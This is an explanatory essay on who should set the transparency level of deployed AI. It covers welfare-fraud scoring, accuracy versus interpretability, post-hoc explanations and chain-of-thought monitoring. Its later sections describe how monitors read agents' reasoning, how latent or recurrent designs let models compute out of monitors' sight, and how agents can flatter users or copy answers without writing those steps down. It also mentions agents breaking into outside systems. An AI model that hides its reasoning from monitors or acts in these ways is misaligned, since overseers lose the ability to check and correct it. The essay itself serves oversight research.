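# Who should set the transparency level of deployed AI systems, and on what basis

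## What does it mean to set an AI system's transparency level?

An AI system's transparency level is how well a given overseer can see and understand how the system reaches its outputs. The system's design and settings determine this level. Raising it can make the system less accurate, slow it down or require more computing power. These drawbacks are the capability cost. Someone has to decide how much of it to accept wherever a system's errors can hurt people, as in lending, medicine, public benefits and, more recently, the work of AI agents that run code and use other software on their own.

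Suppose a benefits agency wants software to pick out applications for closer investigation. It can buy a more accurate system that nobody at the agency can understand, or a less accurate one that shows caseworkers which facts led it to flag an application, so they can compare those facts with the file. If caseworkers catch enough of the second system's mistakes, it does less harm overall. If they accept its scores without checking, the agency has given up accuracy without gaining anything in return.

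Amsterdam chose the readable kind. The city built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later took it apart. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which in its basic form learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

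Each x is one of the 15 facts that Amsterdam used, and each f is the curve for that fact. A last step turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city referred anyone scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Because the score is based on a sum, a caseworker can see how much each fact contributed.

### Disclosure and transparent design

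"Transparency" commonly refers to either disclosure or transparent design. Disclosure means publishing information about a system, such as its purpose, data and test results. It takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets, but it doesn't make the model less capable. Transparent design means building the system so that someone can understand how it works, which may be expensive.

Amsterdam addressed both disclosure and design. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the city described the pilot and Smart Check's purpose, which is disclosure. The same entry promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to a flag, which is design. The city also handed over code and documentation as soon as Lighthouse asked. Rotterdam, whose fraud model came from the consultancy Accenture, was less forthcoming. Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic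 Facts About Government Algorithms* that city officials sent reporters key information by accident.

Neither undertaking replaces the other. From documents about an opaque model, a claimant can learn what data the developer trained it on, but not why her own application scored 0.6. The documents also go out of date. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a static document captures one moment of a system that keeps changing.

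A readable model can still be unfair. In a trial run with no consequences for applicants, Smart Check wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens. The city reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed, and the model also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The city shelved the project that November. The city and Lighthouse found these biases by counting wrong flags in each group. This method doesn't require following the model's arithmetic, so it works just as well on an opaque model, provided somebody releases the results.

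The failed pilot also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. Lighthouse suspected that the problem was a threshold set too low, after the model was trained on data in which more than half the cases counted as worth investigating. The city's own staff had flagged around 7 percent. It is disputed whether readable scoring models have to be less accurate at all.

### Ways of seeing into a system

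Smart Check is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow how it computes its output. A paper scorecard that adds points for income and missed payments is another example.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. Suppose an opaque model flags a claimant. A separate program can change her recorded income, household size and rent one at a time, rerun the model after each change, and report which change moved the score most. This is appealing because the original model doesn't have to change, but the explanation is a guess based on the model's inputs and outputs. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, warn that such methods can satisfy an audience without reflecting the actual decision process. If the system's structure cannot support an answer, they argue,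 the explanation is at best an approximation and at worst misleading.

Language models offer another kind of transparency through the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. An agent checking a benefits file might write that the March rent receipt is missing but the landlord's letter covers the same period, so it will accept the claim. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) cites GPT-5 Thinking as a model that writes such text before it answers, and reports that monitoring the text for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The model writes a chain of thought on the way to its answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, but the text may omit some of what shaped the result, which an interpretable model would show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2025), a paper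 with contributors from several rival laboratories, recommends the method but concedes that it will miss some misbehaviour.

Monitorability is the broader property of how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing, including whether it is misbehaving. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, counts actions and outputs as evidence, along with anything else an overseer can examine. In a typical arrangement, a second language model reads an agent's commands and chain of thought and blocks any command that looks harmful before it runs. The agent is monitorable to the extent that this monitor catches its harmful commands. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that such monitoring relies on across the institute's tests of new models.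 They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### A level for whom?

A system's transparency level depends on who needs information about it, so a design can serve one person well and leave others with nothing. At the benefits agency, an engineer debugging the software needs the code and the internal values. The caseworker needs the reasons for one score, in terms she can check against a file. A claimant who appeals needs to know what would have changed the outcome, and an auditor investigating discrimination needs thousands of past decisions.

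*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard, since adopted, that grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A care robot might score well for accident investigators because it carries the equivalent of a flight recorder, but poorly for its elderly user because it cannot answer "why did you do that?" For language-model agents, UK AISI instead divides the overseer's work by time, into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating after an incident.

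Brännström and colleagues define transparency by the questions that a role has a legitimate need to ask. They studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A rejected candidate wants to know at which step she was eliminated. The hiring manager has to be able to justify choosing one candidate over the others, and whoever hears an appeal must judge whether the facts raised would have changed the decision. On their definition, a system is transparent to a role only if that role's access is enough to answer all of its questions. Access includes both knowing how the system fits together and being able to read the actual values from a particular run. Both are necessary because the values can't be interpreted without knowing how the system fits together, and that knowledge alone doesn't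 show what happened in a particular run.

Partial access can mislead. Suppose a caseworker can see six of the factors that feed into a score but not a seventh. The seventh might override the others, so she cannot safely treat any of the six as the reason for the result. The recruitment tool had a similar flaw, because it sent a minority of candidates to human scorers without showing which ones. An appeals assessor who saw strong answers with uniformly low marks could tell that something was wrong, but not whether software or a person had given the marks.

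Their test requires only that an answer exist in the system, while the IEEE standard also requires that the person receiving the answer understand it. This second requirement matters in practice. In Smith and colleagues' survey on generative AI, 53 percent of people who build AI products said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28 percent of end-users.

### What each party can fix

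The developer, which designs and trains the model, makes the first decisions about transparency. Its choice of architecture determines whether anyone can read a scoring formula, or how much of a language model's reasoning has to pass through text. Some designs allow latent reasoning, which stays in the model's internal numbers and never becomes words. Training also affects transparency. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) report that better basic text prediction and some architectural changes let models do more without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. How much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it controls its chain of thought are both imperfect stand-ins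 for monitorability, but the team concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

Safety, like capability, can compete with readability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, allows in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that grading a model's reasoning steps during training might improve safety even if it makes the chain of thought a worse guide to what the model is doing.

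Outsiders can rarely check these choices, so Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed independently verified reports on opaque serial depth. This is the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something people can read.

The developer decides again how transparent the system is when it sells it. It can pass on the full chain of thought, a summary or nothing, and it decides what the product logs. The recruitment tool's maker knew that people scored some of the interviews, but the tool's interface did not show this.

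Next comes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank, hospital or agency. It picks among the models on offer, and there can be a real choice even between models of equal ability. According to the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. The deployer also decides where people come in. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the same recruitment tool into the municipality's process:

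- If the tool only handles intake and screens out candidates who lack mandatory requirements, recruiters still score everyone else themselves and can say whether a given candidate meets the criteria.
- If its ranking replaces the recruiters' own scores, they can answer that question only in part. They come to the selection meeting with no independent view, and accepting the ranking takes no effort.
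- If a cut-off on the ranking replaces the meeting, no human assessor ever looks at the people below the line, and for them the recruiter cannot answer at all.

The model is identical in all three. The comparison also partly favors the machine. The municipality's old selection meetings left so few records that an appeals assessor could not establish whether staff had followed the procedure. Keeping the tool's scores on file made this partly possible.

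A regulator or court sets conditions of use. It can require every system in a class to reach a fixed minimum level of transparency, whatever its performance, or it can require a context-specific setting, chosen for each use according to its stakes and overseers. It can write an architecture rule, which governs how developers may build a model, or an outcome rule, which sets the score a system must reach in a test of oversight. The EU's AI Act splits its duties between the company that puts a system on the market and the deployer. Someone must be able to check compliance with any such rule, which is why IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* urges governments to build the means of verification before they choose a policy.

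The last party is the affected person, someone the system helps make decisions about, whether or not they use it. They can appeal and sometimes refuse.

By the time an AI system is deployed, earlier decisions have already limited how transparent it can be. If the developer has built a model that reasons latently, no logging option will recover text that the model never wrote. If the seller keeps no record of which route produced a score, the deployer's reviewer can't check it, and a court can't order the disclosure of a record that doesn't exist. A claimant can still complain, but has little on which to base an appeal. Buyers and regulators can influence these decisions only if they act early. A buyer can refuse an unreadable product before signing, and a regulator can announce a rule before developers commit to a design. Amsterdam had unusual freedom because it was both developer and deployer.

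### Possible bases for the decision

One basis for setting the level is expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque system wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly flags 400. Caseworkers spot 10 percent of the opaque system's wrong flags, which leaves 270 people facing a needless investigation. If they spot 40 percent of the readable system's wrong flags, 240 people are left, so the less accurate system does less harm. If they spot only 30 percent, 280 are left, and the opaque system does less harm. The choice therefore depends on how often people catch errors and how bad the errors are. Winfield and colleagues note that an autopilot needs far stricter certification than a music recommender.

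Arguments from rights work differently, because a person keeps her right to contest a decision even when an opaque system would produce better results overall. What she needs to see depends on the right. To have mistakes corrected, she needs to see the mistakes, and to challenge discrimination, she needs to see the factors used in the decision. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026), written after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, makes a related argument from accountability that gains in capability should not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

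Consent could justify a low level of transparency where people have a real choice. For example, a patient might knowingly accept a diagnostic aid that no doctor can explain because it is more accurate. A welfare applicant lacks that choice because she has no other office to apply to. Consent also requires at least disclosure, since people cannot consent to a system they have never heard of.

An argument from competence is that whoever understands the trade-off best should set the transparency level. The developer usually understands the technical side best, but knows little about which errors matter in a benefits office. Knowledge was also divided in the recruitment case. A rejected candidate would know how the interview had felt, but not that the tool scores each answer separately. An appeals assessor would know that and could read the answers and their scores, but could not see how the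 tool produced any one score.

Different errors also harm different parties. When Smart Check missed a faulty application, the city stood to lose money. When it wrongly flagged a sound one during the live pilot, the applicant faced an investigator. Amsterdam chose its fairness measure on this basis, trying to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The vendor of a bought system is the first to decide about its transparency and the applicant is the last, yet the vendor would bear neither loss unless a contract or a law made it pay.

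## Must scoring and diagnostic models be opaque to be accurate?

The benefits agency in the earlier example gave up accuracy when it chose the readable system. Researchers disagree about how often a real agency, bank or hospital would have to give up accuracy to get a readable system.

The case for a trade-off is that a model simple enough to read can miss patterns that a more flexible model would learn. A model like Smart Check, which adds up one curve per fact, cannot in its basic form learn that a recent house move matters only for applicants with irregular incomes. A designer can add a term for that pair of facts, but every added term makes the model harder to read. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, can learn such combinations without a designer specifying them. But a flexible model can also learn accidents of its training data, such as a run of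 frauds on one street, so flexibility doesn't guarantee better predictions about new people.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In 2021 slides on the Philadelphia Fed website, she added that most methods, including very simple ones, are equally accurate on tabular data (records in rows and columns). She also warned that anyone relying on an opaque score assumes its input data are correct. If a clerk types a rent of 9,000 instead of 900, a caseworker who can see that rent dominates the score has a reason to check that field.

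### Why a simple model may do as well

The theoretical support for Rudin's position comes from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

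R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, and L(f) is the loss of model f, a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth. The model with the lowest loss is f*, and the set contains every model in F whose loss is within a margin ε of that minimum. For example, if loss is the error rate and the best lending model misjudges 20 percent of applicants, then with ε at one percentage point the set contains every model in F that misjudges at most 21 percent. A paper scorecard with an error rate of 20.7 percent would belong to it.

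*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one, is likely to contain a simple model. If each model is a point in space, with similar models close together, a large set probably includes at least one whole ball of neighbouring models. Simple classes of model often sit inside complex ones, as every straight line is also a cubic curve whose extra terms are zero. They also tend to approximate the complex models well, so a simple model is rarely far away, and a large enough ball will contain one. On this argument, data with a large Rashomon set shouldn't force a steep trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

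Noise helps to make the set of good models large. Some borrowers default because they lose a job, which no lender could have foreseen, and a more complex model won't predict such cases much better. Noise also leads analysts to choose simpler classes of models, because complex models fit the noise by mistake. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that, on 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio (the share of all models in a class that are good) fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex. This happened because the total number of models grew faster than the number of good ones.

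All this makes an accurate simple model likely under certain conditions, but doesn't guarantee one for any given task. The Rashomon set of a large model class is also hard to measure directly. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests comparing how different methods perform on the same data. If many perform similarly, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model. If one opaque method far outperforms the others, there is less reason to expect that search to succeed.

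The formula does not specify the value of ε, so someone must decide how much loss of capability to accept. A lender might tolerate one extra error per hundred applicants, while a hospital screening for cancer might not.

### What the comparisons found

Evidence that simple models do well is older than the current debate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which simple models often reached over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still be large enough to matter in a clinic.

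*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge, makes a much stronger claim. It reports that a more explainable model could be used without losing accuracy on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 datasets, from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy prediction. But the underlying 2022 study compared the best opaque model with the best simple one on 90 datasets, and the opaque model was more accurate on 68.89 percent of them. The simple model matched or beat it on only about 31 percent. The article's figure can be right only if it counts small losses of accuracy as no loss, and the article doesn't give a threshold.

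More usefully, the study found that the gap varied widely between datasets. It was small on most and very large on a few, while on a few others the simple model was well ahead. The gap tended to be larger where no straight boundary separated the two groups of cases and smaller where the data were noisy, which is consistent with the Rashomon argument. The researchers also set a strict standard for simplicity, allowing at most seven nodes, rules or coefficients on the grounds that people can hold only about seven items in mind. Smart Check, with 15 facts and a curve for each, would not have met it.

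A large gap can also mean that someone tried the wrong readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The opaque model, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It beat the better of two standard readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, by 1.5 to 19 points. On the dataset with the 19-point gap, XNNTab itself came within half a point of XGBoost, though on another dataset it was more than six points behind. XNNTab is a neural network that its designers class as fully interpretable because it breaks its internal values into components that people can describe, which is a looser standard than a scorecard meets.

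The size of the gap between opaque and interpretable models also depends on the measure. In their 2022 study *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues built models for two public-policy tasks. One predicted which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could tutor up to a quarter of them. The other used more than 21,000 house sales near Seattle to predict which homes were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of them. In both tasks, the best opaque model and the best interpretable model differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy.

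Assessors who can visit only a quarter of the houses care more about accuracy among the top-ranked houses than about overall accuracy. Among the houses flagged in that top quarter, XGBoost was correct 85 percent of the time and the best interpretable model 78 percent. On the student task, the two kinds of model tied at 77 percent. Overall accuracy also makes every model in the comparison look better than it is, since a classifier that had learned nothing scored 75 percent on the housing task.

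Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran a larger test of the family of additive models that includes Smart Check. They compared seven such models with seven common machine-learning methods in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Opaque models have improved since then. A tabular foundation model, trained in advance on a great many tables, takes a new table's labelled rows as examples and predicts the remaining rows without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one called TabICLv2 with older methods and with their own, TICL³. They used four collections of datasets, for 386 evaluations in all. Their mean accuracies, in percent,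 were as follows:

| Model | Can a person follow it? | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | No | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, a sequence of trees | No | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | In part | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
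| Logistic regression | Yes | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Explainable boosting machines, the type of model Amsterdam used, were within two percentage points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly ahead on one, which fits what Kruschel and colleagues had found. They trailed the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points, which would mean 140 to 510 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applicants. The claim that readable models match opaque ones on tabular data was roughly right about the opaque models of 2024, but it is now out of date for the best ones. However, Eisenberg and colleagues trained on at most 1,600 rows per dataset. A national benefits agency has far more, so the ranking might differ there.

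TICL³ recovers most of the lost accuracy, but its scores are only partly interpretable. To score an applicant, it starts with a simple weighted sum that applies to everyone. It then uses the foundation model to find the 400 past cases most like hers, fits a correction to those cases and adds it to the sum. She can see exactly how much each fact contributed to her score, but not why the foundation model considered those 400 people similar to her. Her rent might contribute nothing to the sum and still have determined whom the system compared her with. Because each applicant gets her own formula, the agency also has no single rule to publish or teach its caseworkers.

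*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, but included no opaque model for comparison. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short mathematical formula did best at predicting quantities, such as the size of a claim. For sorting cases into two groups, such as flag or don't flag, the boosting machines kept a slight lead, and most of the other methods overlapped in performance. A dataset's size, noisiness and other measured properties were poor predictors of which method would do best. An agency buying a flagging system therefore has to try several readable models on its own data before it can conclude that a readable model would be less accurate.

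Simpler models can also take more computing power to train. In the same tests, a method that looks for the best possible small decision tree took roughly 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller and predicted about as well. An agency would need the extra computing time whenever it trained the model, but not when it scored an applicant.

### Images and free text

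These comparisons all concern tables, where each column already means something to the people using it. Because a single pixel in a chest X-ray means nothing on its own, the model has to construct useful features, such as a shadow with a certain outline, from many thousands of pixels. That step is hard to follow. INSEAD Knowledge lists image-based diagnosis among the applications where only an opaque model may be feasible. In the Philadelphia Fed slides, Rudin takes the opposite view, that interpretable models can equal deep neural networks even in computer vision.

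Part of this dispute is about what counts as interpretable. One well-known design compares patches of a new image with patches from labelled training images and adds up the similarities. A radiologist using it can see that the model matched a shadow in this scan to a tumour in an earlier one, and can use her own knowledge to judge whether the resemblance is convincing. That may be all she needs, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and she cannot follow how.

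People seem most willing to prioritise accuracy over transparency in medicine. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose systems as a deployer would. The participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

Free text, such as a doctor's notes or a claimant's letter, raises a similar problem. A hospital could have staff or a language model turn the notes into columns, such as "smoker: yes", and then apply a readable model to the columns. The score would be easy to check, but any mistake in reading the notes would affect the score, and the readable model couldn't use anything the columns left out. Keeping the language model's reasoning readable has separate drawbacks.

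### How an explanation can misdescribe a model

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, such as a short set of rules that approximates the model's output. If the rules matched the output for every applicant, a bank could use them instead of the model. Otherwise, they must be wrong about the model's output for some applicants, and the bank may not know which.

Many tools explain an opaque model one decision at a time. Two common ones are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights describe how the model behaves close to that applicant, but they depend on which copies the tool made and how much those copies were altered. Some copies may describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's scores for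 them reveal little about how it scores real applicants. SHAP credits each fact about the applicant with its average effect on the score across many combinations of the other facts. It usually has to sample those combinations, so two runs can give different results.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give examples from lending of what can go wrong:

- An explanation cites "employment stability", which the model doesn't use.
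- Two runs of SHAP on the same rejected applicant, with different random seeds, produce two different sets of important facts.
- A bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. It leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man.

In the last case, everything the bank tells her is true. But any one of several changes would have reversed the decision, so whoever writes the explanation can choose the least embarrassing one. The problem is who gets to choose, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve it. An auditor with access to the model could run the missing comparison herself.

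An experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues gives some evidence of how much these tools disagree. They created artificial data in which they knew which facts determined each label, then applied four post-hoc methods to TabICLv2, telling each method how many facts to name. On one task, all four scored between 0.52 and 0.54, where 1 means finding exactly the right facts. On another, LIME scored 0.96 and a version of SHAP only 0.56, although both were explaining the same model.

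Readable models do not automatically do better on this test. TICL³'s weights averaged 0.54 over the four tasks, below LIME's average of about 0.71. But the test checks whether an explanation identifies the facts that matter in the world, and a model may rely on different ones. If a lending model uses postcode as a stand-in for income, a faithful explanation should name postcode. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why she is not creditworthy. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know why the system denied her credit. TICL³'s weights give at least part of that answer because they produced the score.

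Post-hoc explanations can also make a system less capable by slowing it down. In another test by Eisenberg and colleagues, the same version of SHAP took around 54 seconds per case and LIME around 15, while TICL³ produced a prediction and its explanation together in less than a thirtieth of a second. Explaining 10,000 decisions one after another with SHAP would take about 150 hours. Faster tools exist, but they require training another model to produce the explanations.

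### Do people catch more errors?

The usual reason for accepting a less accurate but interpretable model is that people will oversee it better. Bell and colleagues tested part of this claim, that people understand interpretable models better than opaque ones. Each of their 336 participants, who worked in education or real estate, saw one model of each kind. Participants had to predict each model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that most affected its outputs overall.

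Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree picked the fact at the top of the diagram as the most important, whether or not it was. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded people.

The result is weaker than it first appears. All participants, including those given an opaque model, received a ranking of the facts that most affected its output, so the opaque models were less opaque than most that a claimant or caseworker encounters. The second task confused some participants, who named the fact that mattered most for the one student or house they were shown. The survey also took about ten minutes, whereas a caseworker might use the same model for years. The study does, however, undermine the assumption that decision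 trees are inherently easy to understand.

Neither task measured whether people notice when a model is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's workings and others saw only its output, but the models were otherwise identical, so any difference had to come from the display. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But those who saw a clear model were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

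This result is a problem for anyone who justifies readable models on the grounds that they improve oversight. People can get better at understanding a model's rule while getting worse at noticing when it doesn't fit the case at hand. A caseworker who has confirmed that the sum is correct may feel that she has checked the decision, even when the sum leaves out something important about the applicant. However, the participants were not professionals deciding real cases, and a caseworker who has seen hundreds of similar files might react differently.

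Post-hoc explanations carry a related risk. Martens and colleagues argue that a convincing explanation can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A doctor may follow bad advice because the reasons given for it fit what she already believes, even though the model reached the advice some other way. Martens and colleagues did not test this in a trial, but earlier studies that Bell and colleagues review point in the same direction. In one, explanations raised users' confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their final decisions. In another, employees preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them over one with no explanations.

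Readability may still be useful in other settings. The experiments put people in the position of a caseworker with a few minutes per file. An auditor looking for discrimination can spend weeks on a model, and a claimant contesting her score may care about a single number in it. But a deployer that gives up accuracy so that its staff can catch errors needs to check that readability helps them do so.

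### What to measure first

The harm comparison from the benefits agency can be written as a general condition. Let E be the number of people a system wrongly flags and c the share of those wrong flags that staff catch. The readable system leaves fewer people wrongly flagged if

E(readable) × (1 − c(readable)) < E(opaque) × (1 − c(opaque))

With the earlier example's figures, staff would have to catch more than 32.5 percent of the readable system's errors for it to do less harm than the opaque one. If the readable system wrongly flagged 310 people instead of 400, about 13 percent would be enough. So when the accuracy gap is small, a small improvement in oversight can make up for it. But if staff catch fewer errors when they can see the workings, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did, the readable system does more harm even when the two are equally accurate.

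Whoever sets the transparency level therefore needs two measurements that general benchmarks can't provide. The first is the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models on the specific task. To measure it, the agency should compare several readable models with the best opaque one on its own past cases, and count errors among the cases its staff would have time to investigate. The second is a check of what the labels on those past cases record, since a model that perfectly reproduces labels as skewed as Smart Check's will still flag too many people.

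The second measurement is whether the agency's own caseworkers catch more errors with the readable system than with the opaque one. The agency can randomly assign caseworkers to one system or the other, give them a mix of ordinary files and files it knows the system gets wrong, and keep the caseload at its normal level. It should count the correct flags they overrule as well as the wrong ones they catch, since a caseworker who rejects every flag will catch every wrong one.

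## What does it cost to keep a language model's reasoning readable?

A language-model agent that reads claimants' letters and works through their files computes each word from billions of numbers that a caseworker can't interpret, rather than from a short formula she could check. But she can read its chain of thought, and so can a second model acting as a monitor. Developers have given up little for this kind of transparency so far, because language models have had to write their reasoning down to solve long problems. Newer models need to write less. A developer that wants to keep the reasoning readable may have to use more computing power, accept a weaker model or turn down a more efficient design.

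### Why long reasoning passes through text

Almost all large language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and write one token at a time. For each new token, a standard transformer goes through four steps:

1. It turns every token so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes the lists up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine a token's numbers with those that the layer below produced for earlier tokens.
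3. It uses the top layer's numbers to choose the next token.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again at the bottom.

In a language model, results pass from lower layers to higher ones but not back down. Suppose a model has three layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. Working out a claimant's entitlement takes ten steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. By the top layer, the model has done only three. Moving to a later token doesn't help by itself, because the bottom layer has no access to what the top layer worked out earlier. But if the model writes "countable income: 412", that figure becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass, and the model can do three more steps. To finish all ten, it has to write down three interim results.

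A model doesn't need to write out work that it can do in parallel. Comparing 50 receipts with 50 bank entries takes many operations, but no comparison depends on another, so a model could do them all in one pass. It needs to write when a task takes a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) makes this argument informally, and complexity theory gives it some support. If widely believed conjectures hold, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no circuit with only a few layers of operations can solve. One of them is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance.

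The argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that takes little thought. An agent may need only a step or two to flatter a user or to copy an answer it should have worked out, and it can take those steps without writing them down.

Some designs reduce a model's need to write out its intermediate steps. A looped transformer sends each token's numbers through the same layers several times before choosing the next token. With four loops, the three-layer model could do twelve steps in one go and give the claimant's entitlement without writing any interim results. A recurrent network carries a set of unreadable numbers forward from each token to the next, so a hidden calculation can continue for as long as the text does. A model with a continuous latent chain of thought feeds the top layer's numbers back in as the next input, in place of a written token.

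### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a poor measure of how much a model can do between one written token and the next, since one kind of layer can do more than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more careful one. The three Google DeepMind researchers break a network down into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the longest path through it, and the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

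Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

C can be any circuit that computes f and is not vastly bigger than the network. Without that size limit, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. The researchers then mark some points in the computation as readable, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

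If each layer of the three-layer model takes in four numbers and puts out four, it needs four steps to compute an output number. It multiplies the four inputs by four weights in one step, since the multiplications can happen at once, then adds the products in pairs in two steps and applies a simple function to the total in one more. Each layer therefore has a depth of 4, and the three layers together have a depth of 12. If the developer runs the same three layers four times per token, the depth rises to 48, but the model still stores 48 weights. Without this repetition, the model can carry out a chain of 120 steps over ten tokens, but it has to pass through text after every 12.

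These figures are upper bounds, because someone might find a shallower circuit that does the same job. Finding the shallowest one is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give upper bounds for real models. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model they examined and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

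Recurrence changes this. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds grow as follows, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each token's list of numbers:

standard transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

With 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the first expression comes to 1,740 and the second to about 1.6 million. A looped transformer is much closer to the standard one, because running all its layers four times multiplies L by four and so the depth by about four, whereas recurrence in this example multiplies the depth by about 900. A model that keeps a permanent memory in unreadable form has no bound on its depth, because any amount of earlier computation could have produced the memory's contents.

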